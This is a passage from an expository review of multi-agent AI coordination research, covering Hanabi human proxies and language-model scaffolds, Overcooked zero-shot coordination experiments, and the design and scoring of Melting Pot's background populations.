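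One participant complained about the Other-Play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Siu and colleagues point out that some Other-Play agents use colour hints to signal a discard, which a person could learn only by watching the agent for a long time. The study was small, and the two agents did not play the same decks, so it doesn't show that they are equally good partners. But *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a larger experiment with 241 people, also found that the team's score was a relatively poor predictor of which agents people liked. Better predictors were how varied an agent's actions were and how well it played with other AI agents.

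The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held its contest for human-compatible agents in 2021. Each of 21 people played two games with each of seven agents. Kantack won with an agent called Cyclone, which he built in three steps:

1. He listed 12 things that human players pay attention to, such as the chance that a card is playable. Cyclone multiplies each by a weight, adds them up, and picks the move with the highest total.
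2. He adjusted the weights to fit 376 of his own decisions. The resulting clone chose the same move as he had 64% of the time.
3. He trained a second version to score as highly as possible with the clone.

The second version learned to complement a human partner instead of copying one. It discarded more readily than the clone, probably because it was better at judging which cards were safe to lose. It also relied less on the convention that a card singled out by a hint is playable, because people often single out cards that aren't. Kantack had modelled only one person, but Cyclone still won with an average of 16.5 points.

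### Simulated human partners

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) replaces human partners with proxies, programs that imitate people, which makes tests cheap and repeatable. The organisers collected 147,621 two- and three-player games from hanab.live, all played by people using the site's H-Group conventions. They built the proxies in two stages.

In the first stage, a neural network learns to predict a human player's next move, which is called behavioural cloning. Clones play well in familiar positions but badly in unfamiliar ones. In three-player games, teams of clones lost all their lives about 71% of the time. In the second stage, the clone improves through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human habits. Training minimises

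(1 − λ) × (reinforcement learning loss) + λ × *D*(clone, proxy)

*D* measures how far the proxy's move probabilities are from the clone's, and λ, which was between 0.1 and 0.3, is the weight of the penalty. After this stage, three-player teams lost all their lives in only 0.27% of games. When the organisers set λ to zero, the agents moved away from human conventions and played badly with the clones.

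The organisers checked in several ways that the proxies still played like people. In games held back from training, the two-player proxies predicted 63% of human moves and the three-player proxies about 44%, which is 3 to 8 percentage points lower than the clones. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did. In one game that the organisers went through move by move, 88% of the moves followed the conventions. These checks relied on records of human play, and the organisers had not yet tested the proxies with live players, which they call the ultimate validation.

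They released only 3,079 of the human games, partly to encourage methods that need little human data. They keep the proxies on their own server, so that nobody can train an agent to exploit the proxies' particular habits. Entrants must register in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games for each team size. These were the first average scores:

| Method | With two-player proxies | With three-player proxies |
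|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | – |
| Trained to partner a clone | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Trained with a varied population of self-play agents | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by penalised self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek R1, with the conventions explained | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
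| Clone | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *The proxies themselves* | *22.76* | *20.86* |

Off-Belief Learning, which used no human games, did best with two players. The organisers had no three-player version of it to test. DeepSeek R1, a language model from January 2025, did best with three players, but it played only 100 games. The small amount of released data seems to have held back the methods that learned from people. An agent trained to partner a clone trained on the full dataset averaged 22.59 with the two-player proxies, almost as much as the proxies themselves.

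The challenge also has an optional second part, in which agents predict human moves. The clone predicted them more accurately than any other entrant in two-player games but was the worst at playing with the proxies. Off-Belief Learning predicted human moves less accurately but scored almost 19 points more than the clone when playing with the proxies. Knowing what a person would usually do is not enough to make an agent a good partner, because a single early mistake can lead to positions absent from the human data.

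The proxies represent one community of experienced players. The Off-Belief agent in the Johns Hopkins contest averaged roughly 12.5 with real people, while the one tested with the proxies averaged 21.04. The two tests may have used different versions of the agent, but the gap suggests that a high score with the proxies may not carry over to people who don't share the site's conventions.

### Language models and their scaffolds

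*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi. Each model played in teams of two to five copies of itself, with the same 10 decks for each team size. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek R1. All date from mid-2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have come out since, so the scores don't show what language models can do in late 2026.

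A language model needs a scaffold, the prompts, memory and code that make it act as a player. Ramesh and colleagues compared three, named after characters in the Sherlock Holmes stories:

- **Watson** gives the model the current state of the game, including what hints have directly told each player.
- **Sherlock** adds what follows from those hints. If a hint points out one red card, for example, the scaffold notes that the player's other cards are not red. It also gives strategy advice and tells the model to calculate probabilities.
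- **Mycroft** removes this help. The model has to work out what everyone knows and write notes for its own next turn.

Models trained to reason at length before answering generally scored above 13 with Watson, while the others scored below 10. With Sherlock, the best models averaged 15 to 18, and Grok-3-mini reached 18.0 with three players. Sherlock's extra information lowered the scores of most non-reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lost about 4 points. With Mycroft, the four best models scored 2.7 points less on average than with Sherlock. The loss ranged from about 1.2 points for o3 to 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

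These scores are lower than those of specialised agents. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) presents R3D2, a reinforcement learning agent that reads the game as text, which lets it play in teams of any size. Ramesh and colleagues report that it scores at least 20 in self-play with two to four players and about 18 with five.

The comparison with people is less clear. Ramesh and colleagues put experienced players at about 18 to 23 points, using 80,699 scores that people logged on the website BoardGameGeek. They place the best models at about the 75th percentile of these players in one appendix and at the lower quartile in another. The lower quartile fits their overall conclusion that the models trail experienced people. Estimates of the human average vary widely even on hanab.live. Kantack cites 17 points for pairs, whereas the two-player games behind the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*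 average 23.09. That dataset has no scores of zero, so it seems to leave out games where the team ran out of lives. Bard and colleagues warned in 2019 that people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is impossible, which also distorts the averages.

Most of the points the models missed did not depend on theory of mind, since the level 1 Off-Belief agent scores nearly 21 through literal play alone. They lost points through more basic mistakes. GPT-4o kept repeating hints, and Llama 4 Maverick played cards without enough information about them. In one game, a model played a green 5 when the green stack was at 2, and its stated reason was that this would raise the score by three.

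### Why one model's scores range from 5 to 14

DeepSeek R1 has played Hanabi in at least four studies, with very different results. It averaged 6 points in *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of planning and social games. In *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), it scored 30 on a 100-point scale, which is 7.5 out of 25.

| Study | Players | R1's partners | Average out of 25 |
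|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 2 | Copies of itself | 6 |
| Ramesh and colleagues | 2 | Copies of itself | 14.2 |
| *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* | 2 | Human proxies | 5.43, or 9.91 with conventions explained |
| *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* | 3 | Human proxies | 14.38, or 14.62 with conventions explained |
| Liang and colleagues | 5 | Copies of itself | 7.5 |

The scoring rule explains part of the variation. A team that loses all its lives scores zero in the Ad-Hoc challenge but keeps its points in Ramesh and colleagues' tests. R1's median score with the two-player proxies was zero even when the prompt explained the conventions, so it lost all its lives in at least half of its games. Its mean was 9.91, so it must have averaged about 20 or more in the other games. The same play would have scored considerably higher under the more lenient rule.

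The prompt may have contributed too. The version printed in the Ad-Hoc paper gives the team three hint tokens and eight lives instead of eight and three. A model told it has eight lives may take too many risks. But the printed prompt is for the three-player game, where R1 did better, so the effect is unclear.

The gap between 6 and 14.2 can't be explained by scoring or partners, because both studies used copies of R1 and, according to Ramesh and colleagues, both let teams keep their points. The SPIN-Bench prompt isn't obviously worse either. When Ramesh and colleagues tested Grok-3-mini on one five-player deck, it averaged 14.5 with that prompt, 12.2 with Watson and 16.1 with Sherlock. One possible cause is how the studies handled invalid answers. Yao and colleagues let a model retry an illegal move up to ten times before counting the game as lost. Ramesh and colleagues kept asking for a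 valid answer or resumed the game from the same point, and they report that DeepSeek models sometimes answered in the wrong format. They also criticise SPIN-Bench for not reporting how many games or which decks it used, which makes the gap hard to investigate.

Games ending early may also have contributed to the low score in LLM-Hanabi. R1's games lasted 26 "rounds" on average. These must be single turns, because five players would run out of cards long before each had taken 26 turns. Ramesh and colleagues found that a game typically needs at least 60 turns, so most of the LLM-Hanabi games seem to have ended less than halfway through.

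### Mixed teams of language models

Most of these tests use self-play. Ramesh and colleagues also tested a mixed team and report that language models cope with unfamiliar partners better than reinforcement learning agents do. In the Mycroft setting, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points, averaged over teams of two to five players.

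That is about what we would expect if the two models played together as well as each plays with copies of itself. Grok-3-mini held between a fifth and a half of the seats, or 32% on average. If the score rose in proportion to its share of seats, the gain would be about 0.32 × (14.9 − 11.3) = 1.2 points. The mixed teams did at least that well, so there is no sign of the collapse seen with ACHA or SAD agents.

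However, this result comes from one pair of models in one scaffold, with only 10 decks per team size. Mismatched conventions also had little room to lower the scores, because players who average 11 to 15 points probably use few conventions of any kind. Both models received the same detailed instructions. R1's results with the two-player proxies suggest that partners with strong conventions of their own may be harder for a language model to play with, although differences in scoring and prompts prevent a direct comparison. A proper test of the claim would need many pairs of models, including models that score above the 21 points available from literal play.

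### Scoring theory of mind separately

Since a Hanabi score mixes theory of mind with memory, counting and caution, Liang and colleagues tried to measure theory of mind directly. Whenever a model gives a hint, it writes down its reason and predicts how its teammate will interpret the hint. The teammate writes down what it thinks the hint meant. After the game, another language model compares these statements and gives two scores:

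- **First-order:** how well the teammate's interpretation matches the hinter's reason.
- **Second-order:** how well the hinter's prediction matches the teammate's interpretation.

Across 14 models, game points correlated at 0.76 with the first-order score and 0.58 with the second-order score. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will interpret you. With only 14 models, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. More capable models may also do better at both the game and the written statements, without one causing the other.

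A model can evidently explain hints well and still play badly. Llama-3.3-70B had a higher average theory-of-mind score than QwQ-32B, 75.8 against 72.1, but earned only about a quarter as many game points. The theory-of-mind scores are also easier to earn than they appear, because the hinter and the teammate are copies of the same model and are likely to describe a hint in similar terms. Pairing different models would better test whether a model understands others. Having people check the judge's ratings would also help, since Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these could be biased.

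### Does training on Hanabi teach cooperation?

If Hanabi draws on general cooperative skill, practice at it should help in other cooperative tasks. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small four-billion-parameter model. They released two datasets, HanabiLogs, with 1,520 games played by language models, and HanabiRewards, with 560 games in which a model also rated every possible move from −1 to 1. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate games from HanabiLogs raised its Hanabi score by only about 1 point. They report that reinforcement learning on about 6,000 of o3's rated positions from HanabiRewards raised the score from 4.8 to 12.3 with Sherlock and from 1.7 to 8.3 with Mycroft.

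Ten copies of the trained model then played a group guessing game, in which each player chooses a number and the sum has to match a hidden target within 50 rounds. The players can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. The model won 61.0% of 200 games before training and 73.0% afterwards. In a repeat, it went from 60.5% to 71.5%, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

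What the model learned is less clear. Success in the guessing game depends on not overreacting. If the total is 20 too low and all ten players add 20, the group overshoots by 180. A player could avoid this by reasoning about the others, or simply by learning to make smaller changes when the feedback keeps reversing. The second approach requires keeping track of past rounds, and another result suggests that training improved this ability. The model's accuracy on a test of remembering events in very long texts rose from 37.2% to 43.6%. Better instruction following is a less likely explanation, since the model's average score on an instruction-following test rose only from 30.9% to 31.5%, which is within the margin of error. But the guessing game may reward the habit of giving a valid answer every round, which the model also practises in Hanabi training.

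Ramesh and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of better cooperation, but they compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so they cannot tell whether the gain came from better cooperation or better memory. A useful comparison would be a model trained for just as long on a one-player game with the same kind of note-taking. If that model improved as much at group guessing, training with other players would explain little of the gain.

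## Overcooked and coordination without prior agreement

Overcooked is a purely cooperative game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. In the original version both players can see everything, so neither needs to give the other information, as players must in Hanabi. Agents trained in self-play still fail with unfamiliar partners in some kitchens. Later experiments suggest that many of them fail because they never encountered the situations a new partner creates, rather than because they learned incompatible conventions.

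### The kitchen and its score

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, turned the video game Overcooked into a test for AI agents. The kitchen is a grid, and on each step a player can move one square, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it, such as an onion to pick up. To make soup, the players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving point. Each soup earns the team 20 points, whoever did the work. Melting Pot's Collaborative Cooking games follow the same idea.

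Most studies use the same five layouts:

| Layout | What the players have to coordinate |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving around a small space without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work between two rooms, one better placed for filling pots and the other for serving |
| Coordination Ring | Going the same way round a narrow loop |
| Forced Coordination | Passing onions and dishes over a counter to the player who has the pots and the serving point |
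| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a central counter, which is quicker than carrying them round it |

In every layout except Forced Coordination, one player can make and serve soup alone. A good score may therefore come from one fast cook whose partner stays out of the way. The shared score also doesn't show who did what. In a study reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people tended to deliver the soup and leave the onions to the AI, but this split made no visible difference to the team's score.

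### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues tested whether an agent needs to learn about people to work well with them. They recorded about 16 games between people in each layout and used behavioural cloning to build a rough model of a human player. They then trained one set of agents with this model, another by self-play, and a third in a population of agents that learned together.

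Sixty people each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than both alternatives in three layouts and about the same as the better alternative in the other two. Their advantage was larger with a simulated person than with real people, probably because real people adapt to an agent's habits.

Some of those habits were rigid. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, their play usually relied on traffic going in one direction, and they kept colliding with a person coming the other way until the person gave in.

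Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The human model behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so it may have helped simply by exposing its partner to a wider range of situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because a planning program that can handle any situation also did badly with the simulated person. They suggested training a single agent on many different kitchens as a further test.

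### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human model with a varied pool of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random starting point.
2. Save a copy of each agent before training, when it earns half its final reward, and at the end. This gives 96 partners.
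3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent with partners drawn from the pool. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The separate training runs are meant to supply different conventions, and the early copies different levels of skill.

In a study with 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games, teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with self-play agents, agents from a jointly trained population, or agents trained with a human model. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agents to all three, though the preference over agents trained with a human model was barely significant (*p* = 0.047). That human model came from only five recorded games per layout, so agents trained with a more accurate one might have performed better. Still, the result shows that an agent can learn to work well with people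 in this game without human data.

The early copies were essential. With a simulated person, Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 10.6 deliveries a game, but only 4.7 if their training pool contained just the fully trained partners. The number of training runs mattered less, since a pool with all three copies from each of only four runs still gave 8.4 deliveries. This suggests that the agents mainly needed practice with partners who stand still, move slowly or leave things in odd places. If conflicting conventions were the main obstacle, 32 independent experts should have prepared them better than copies from four runs at different stages of training.

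The pool does not cover everything a partner might do, because all its members learned to pursue the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person trying to make tomato soup and a Fictitious Co-Play agent ruining it by adding onions. *PopGen* (2026) tests agents with partners that each do only part of the job. When the partner only plated and served soup, self-play agents never put an onion in the pot, Fictitious Co-Play agents added few, and agents trained with the paper's own method added about five a game.

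### Unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions?

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) revisited the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. They noticed that the 2019 agents could fail even in Cramped Room, where there is little to agree on. If a person left plates on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, although it had learned every step needed to make more soup.

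An agent can fail with an unfamiliar partner for two reasons. It may reach a state so unlike its training that it acts badly even though a sensible move is available. Or the two players may have incompatible conventions, so that each acts sensibly given what it expects, but their expectations conflict. Wider experience fixes the first problem but not the second, because an agent can know that both conventions exist without knowing which one its partner is using.

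Gessler and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a variant of the cat-and-dog game from the Off-Belief Learning paper. Alice sees the pet and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights for a dog. Bob can always read the answer from the bulb, whichever button Alice presses, so they need no prior agreement. Self-play pairs still fail when they swap partners, because each Bob has only seen the bulbs for the button his own Alice prefers. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with everyone.

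To separate the two causes in Overcooked, the researchers trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more with the following change:

1. Pair the agents with one another, let them play, and save every tenth state of the kitchen in a common pool.
2. Train each agent with copies of itself, but start each game from a state drawn from the pool.
3. Repeat this ten times, keeping the total amount of training the same as for ordinary self-play.

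The agents see the situations that strangers create but never train with a stranger, so they can't learn a joint convention by practising together. These were the average scores:

| Layout | Ordinary, with copies | Ordinary, with strangers | Added states, with copies | Added states, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
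| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two layouts there was no problem to solve. In the other three, the added states considerably raised scores with strangers. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

That is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap between scores with copies and scores with strangers shrank by almost 90%, but less so for Coordination Ring, where it shrank by only 40%. Part of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring arose because some agents found faster strategies with their own copies, scoring around 300. The ten agents also drew on one pool of states, so their training was not fully independent, and the shared starting points may have led them to similar habits.

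*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) provides further evidence that conventions matter in Coordination Ring. In its study with 25 people, 2,349 of the 5,000 situations examined matched a specific convention with a probability above 50%. A good score with strangers in the original layouts is thus evidence that an agent copes with unexpected situations, but weak evidence that it can work out a partner's conventions, except perhaps in Coordination Ring.

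### Hidden recipes

The new version of the game requires some form of communication. The program picks a recipe at random, and only a player near a particular block can see it. In the tests, players saw only two squares in each direction, started in random positions and lost 20 points for serving the wrong soup.

A cook who can't see the recipe has to learn it from the other player, and no amount of practice in odd situations reveals what an arbitrary signal means. Self-play agents invent private codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With a stranger, they stall or keep serving the wrong soup. Gessler and colleagues built three kinds of kitchen around this problem:

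- **Grounded Coordination.** The informed player can pay points to press a button that shows the recipe to its partner, much like removing the barrier in the original cat-and-dog game.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation.** There is no button, but the game signals when a delivery is correct. Strangers can use this feedback to work out what each other's signals mean as they play.
- **Demo Cook.** The informed player can start cooking the right recipe, and its partner can infer the recipe from the ingredients.

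The table gives average scores in the simpler kitchen of each kind, first with copies and then with strangers.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Added states | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Demo Cook | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |

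Adding states no longer solves the problem in the first two kitchens. Other-Play, which shuffles the ingredient names, mostly helps agents avoid mistakes that hurt their score and does not get them to cook successfully. Fictitious Co-Play has the smallest gap in all three kitchens, but only because its agents also score poorly with copies of themselves. Its pool here came from 8 training runs instead of 32, which may have hurt its performance.

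Demo Cook is a partial exception. Adding states cut the gap by about 60% in its simpler kitchen, slightly more than in the old Counter Circuit, but barely reduced it in its larger kitchen. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses only the simpler kitchen to test whether agents can communicate through their behaviour, so better scores could partly reflect greater familiarity with the states.

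A high score with strangers would show a different skill in each kind of kitchen: choosing a reliable signal over an easier one, learning a partner's code during the game, or inferring intentions from actions. None of the four methods produced agents that scored nearly as well with strangers as in self-play in all three.

### Unfamiliar kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran essentially the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They trained agents only by self-play, in a huge variety of generated kitchens that excluded the five original layouts. The agents still worked better with unfamiliar partners in those layouts than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained there. In 100 other new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero, as did agents trained with E3T, a form of self-play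 that adds randomness to the partner's moves. Both kinds of agent had learned sequences of moves that worked only in the kitchen where they had trained.

Eighty people then played in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens, scored higher than the new agents. But the new agents collided with people less often, and people found them more adaptable and less frustrating. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person who plays inefficiently can lower the score, in which case the lower-scoring agent may be the better partner.

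Agents trained across many kitchens still need varied training partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that some agents trained across many kitchens preferred to go clockwise in Coordination Ring, while others preferred anticlockwise. They also tested a foraging game in which two agents have to meet at the same one of two goals. With new partners and new goal locations, agents trained only on varied environments earned about half the reward of agents that had also trained with varied partners.

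Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained a pool of partners across many kitchens, saved them at several stages as in Fictitious Co-Play, and trained a new agent with them. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next, including its partner's moves. It scored higher than five other methods when playing with 73 people in the same two layouts, which it had not seen in training. The comparison did not include E3T, the best scorer in the 2025 study, so it is unclear whether the new agent would beat it.

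In both studies, the generator makes unfamiliar layouts by reusing the walls of the five original ones, moving the pots, onions, dishes and serving points, and sometimes rotating the result. The recipe never changes, so a good score is evidence that an agent has learned to make onion soup without relying on fixed positions, but not that it could help with a new task.

### Language models as cooks

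Language models don't need to train in a particular kitchen, but the tests built for them often don't include an unfamiliar partner. *DuoCook* (2026) tests five models that take images as well as text. Across 20 kitchens, they completed between 7.5% and 35.0% of orders, and the best two outperformed a scripted program. However, one model controls both cooks, the game pauses until it responds, and the software handles the walking. The score therefore measures planning and scheduling, but not the ability to understand a partner.

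Other tests use two separate players. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) gives them different equipment and different knowledge of the task, but lets them talk, so they can agree on a plan instead of inferring one. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), the teammate is silent. One of the language-model players is prompted to infer the teammate's intent from its position, what it is holding and which stations are nearby. If that player does well, it is partly because the prompt specifies what to look for.

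*CausalPlan* (2025) comes closer to a test with strangers, pairing language models of up to 70 billion parameters with separately trained agents and with clones of human players. But it uses the five original layouts, which have one recipe and no hidden information. Unlike OvercookedV2, none of these four tests requires a model to learn hidden information from an independent partner without talking.

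## Melting Pot and unfamiliar co-players

Hanabi and Overcooked are purely cooperative, and researchers who test agents in them have to find or train unfamiliar partners themselves. Melting Pot includes a fixed set of unfamiliar players, which its designers at DeepMind trained only for use in testing. They put these players into small simulated worlds, most of which are mixed-motive games. Some tests call for cooperation, but in others an agent scores highest by exploiting the unfamiliar players or letting them do the work.

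### Substrates, background populations and scenarios

The 2021 Melting Pot paper by Leibo and colleagues sums up the design in one line:

substrate + background population = scenario

The substrate is the world's setting and rules, including the map, the objects and what earns a reward. The background population is a set of bots trained by the benchmark's designers. Researchers may train their agents in the substrate by any method and for as long as they like, but never with the bots. In the test, these agents, called the focal population, play with the bots for the first time. The agents can react to what they see but do not train further.

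Putting different bots into an existing game gives agents a new problem with less work than building a new game. Leibo and colleagues made about 85 scenarios this way from 21 games, which they call substrates. The design also helps explain failures. If agents do well in training and badly in the test, the likely cause is the unfamiliar players, because the agents already know the game.

The scenarios mix agents and bots in different proportions:

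- **Resident mode.** The focal agents outnumber the bots. This tests whether cooperation within the group survives a few strangers.
- **Visitor mode.** The bots outnumber the focal agents. This often tests whether a newcomer can recognise the local conventions and fit in.
- **Universalisation mode.** There are no bots, and copies of a single focal agent fill every place. This tests what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

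A few scenarios are half and half.

Universalisation mode shows when agents rely on a fixed division of labour. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, players have to keep two chemical processes running. Agents trained with a method called OPRE averaged 237.9 points with their training partners but 1.5 when copies of one agent filled every place. Each agent had apparently learned part of the job and relied on the others for the rest. Specialists can also struggle in the other modes, because the program draws each focal player at random from the trained group and may pick too many of one kind.

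### How the score works

The main measure is the focal per-capita return, the average reward of the focal agents. For a scenario with *N* players, let *cᵢ* be 1 if player *i* is a focal agent and 0 if it is a bot, let *m* be the number of focal agents, and let *E*[*Rᵢ*] be player *i*'s expected total reward in an episode. Then

focal per-capita return = (1/*m*) × Σ*ᵢ* *cᵢ* × *E*[*Rᵢ*]

If three focal agents earn 100, 80 and 60 points while four bots earn 5 each, the score is the focal agents' average, 80. It would still be 80 if the bots earned nothing.

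Rewards differ greatly in size between games, so Leibo and colleagues rescale them:

performance score = (agent's return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

The lowest and highest returns are those of the worst and best agents tested in that scenario, so a score of 1 means only that no other agent in the comparison did better. To set rough limits, the researchers included an agent that moves at random and an "exploiter", which trains directly in the test scenario to maximise its own reward. In one scenario the random agent earned 69.1, the exploiter 722.6 and a third agent 354.5. The third agent's score is (354.5 − 69.1) / (722.6 − 69.1) = 0.44.

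The researchers also propose two secondary measures, the bots' average reward and how equally the bots share it, as a sign of how the agents might affect people. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), the report on the second version, explains why everyone's total reward is not the main measure. That total is always zero in a purely competitive game, so it could not be used across the whole suite.

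### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

In Clean Up, seven players earn a point for each apple they eat. The apples grow in an orchard, more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, and beyond a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Anyone can clean the river, but only by leaving the orchard, so each player would prefer that someone else did it. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player for 50 steps.

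In Commons Harvest, players also earn a point per apple, but the apples grow back only if others are nearby:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowing per step | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. A patch with only one or two apples left recovers very slowly, and an empty patch never regrows. A player alone would leave the last apple until near the end of the episode, but in a group someone else may take it first.

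Both games are sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperating means behaving in a certain way over many steps instead of choosing a single move. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, give a formal definition, which is easiest to follow from one player's point of view. Let *C*(*k*) be the average reward of a player who cooperates when *k* of the other *N* − 1 players do, and *D*(*k*) the average reward of one who defects. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

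1. everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting: *C*(*N* − 1) > *D*(0);
2. cooperating with cooperators beats cooperating alone: *C*(*N* − 1) > *C*(0); and
3. defecting pays more than cooperating, *D*(*k*) > *C*(*k*), when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

A graph of *C* and *D* against *k* is called a Schelling diagram. Guo and colleagues draw one for each of their games to check that the game is a dilemma.

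### Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix

Several substrates turn a payoff table into a world that players move around in. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, eight players collect green "cooperate" tokens and red "defect" tokens. When one player fires a beam at another, both receive rewards that depend on the tokens each of them holds. The share of each token in a player's inventory determines how much weight that move gets when the rewards are calculated.

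Suppose a player with three cooperate tokens and one defect token meets someone who has only defect tokens. The first player's weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player exploits the other), the rewards are

first player: 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

defector: 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4

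These are the payoffs in Melting Pot 2.0. In the 2021 version, the reward for exploiting a cooperator was 4 instead of 5. In 2.0, every player also starts with one token of each kind, so nobody can be a pure defector. An opponent who adds six defect tokens to the starting pair would get 3.78 in this encounter, and the first player would get 0.66.

Cooperation therefore comes in degrees, and committing to either move takes time. Players cannot see one another's inventories, but they can watch what others pick up and choose whom to approach, a choice the ordinary payoff table lacks.

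### How the designers make the bots

Leibo and colleagues build a background population in three steps.

1. **Specification.** The designer decides how the bot should behave and chooses rewards that will produce it. The software records events such as eating an apple or cleaning the river, and the designer can reward a bot for any of them. For more complicated behaviour, they train a "puppet", a network that learns to pursue whichever goal it receives, and then write a short program that sets the goals. One puppet in Clean Up cleans only while other players are cleaning.
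2. **Training.** Bots have to cope with agents they have never met. The designers therefore train them alongside other bots, some of which are likely to behave as the focal agents will.
3. **Quality control.** Each candidate plays 10 to 30 episodes with familiar and unfamiliar bots. The designers reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

A bot can look more socially skilled than it is. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, the apples are in rooms with two entrances, so two players have to guard a room together and trust each other not to overharvest. The researchers did not know how to train agents to trust, so they penalised bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The trained bots guard one entrance and eat only the apples on their own side, which makes them reliable partners even though they have no concept of trust.

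Some scenarios require agents to pay close attention to the other players. The river in Clean Up usually needs two cleaners, but one bot helps only while at least two others are cleaning. If a focal agent cleaning with the bot and one other player decides that three cleaners are too many and goes back to the orchard, the bot leaves too, and the remaining cleaner can't keep up. The group does best by keeping three cleaners, even though two would usually be enough.

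### What counts as a good response

The choice of bots determines which behaviour scores well, and that behaviour isn't always cooperation. In one Clean Up scenario, three focal agents join four altruists who clean constantly and rarely eat. The focal agents are meant to eat apples and leave the cleaning to the altruists. Agapiou and colleagues point out that this is also best for the group, since the apples would otherwise go to waste.

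That defence doesn't work for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo and colleagues describe exploitation as the rational objective for a focal agent that joins seven unconditional cooperators. With the newer payoffs, each exploitation earns the agent 5 instead of 3 but lowers the pair's total from 6 to 5. In Territory: Open, where players claim land by colouring it, a busy but mostly peaceful stranger joins eight focal agents. The suggested response is often to shoot it early, which removes it for the rest of the episode.

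The score also doesn't measure how the focal agents divide their rewards. In Commons Harvest: Closed, where one player can guard a room full of apples, the scenario descriptions present keeping others out as the solution. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that taking turns might produce as much reward with less inequality, but that would not raise the score.

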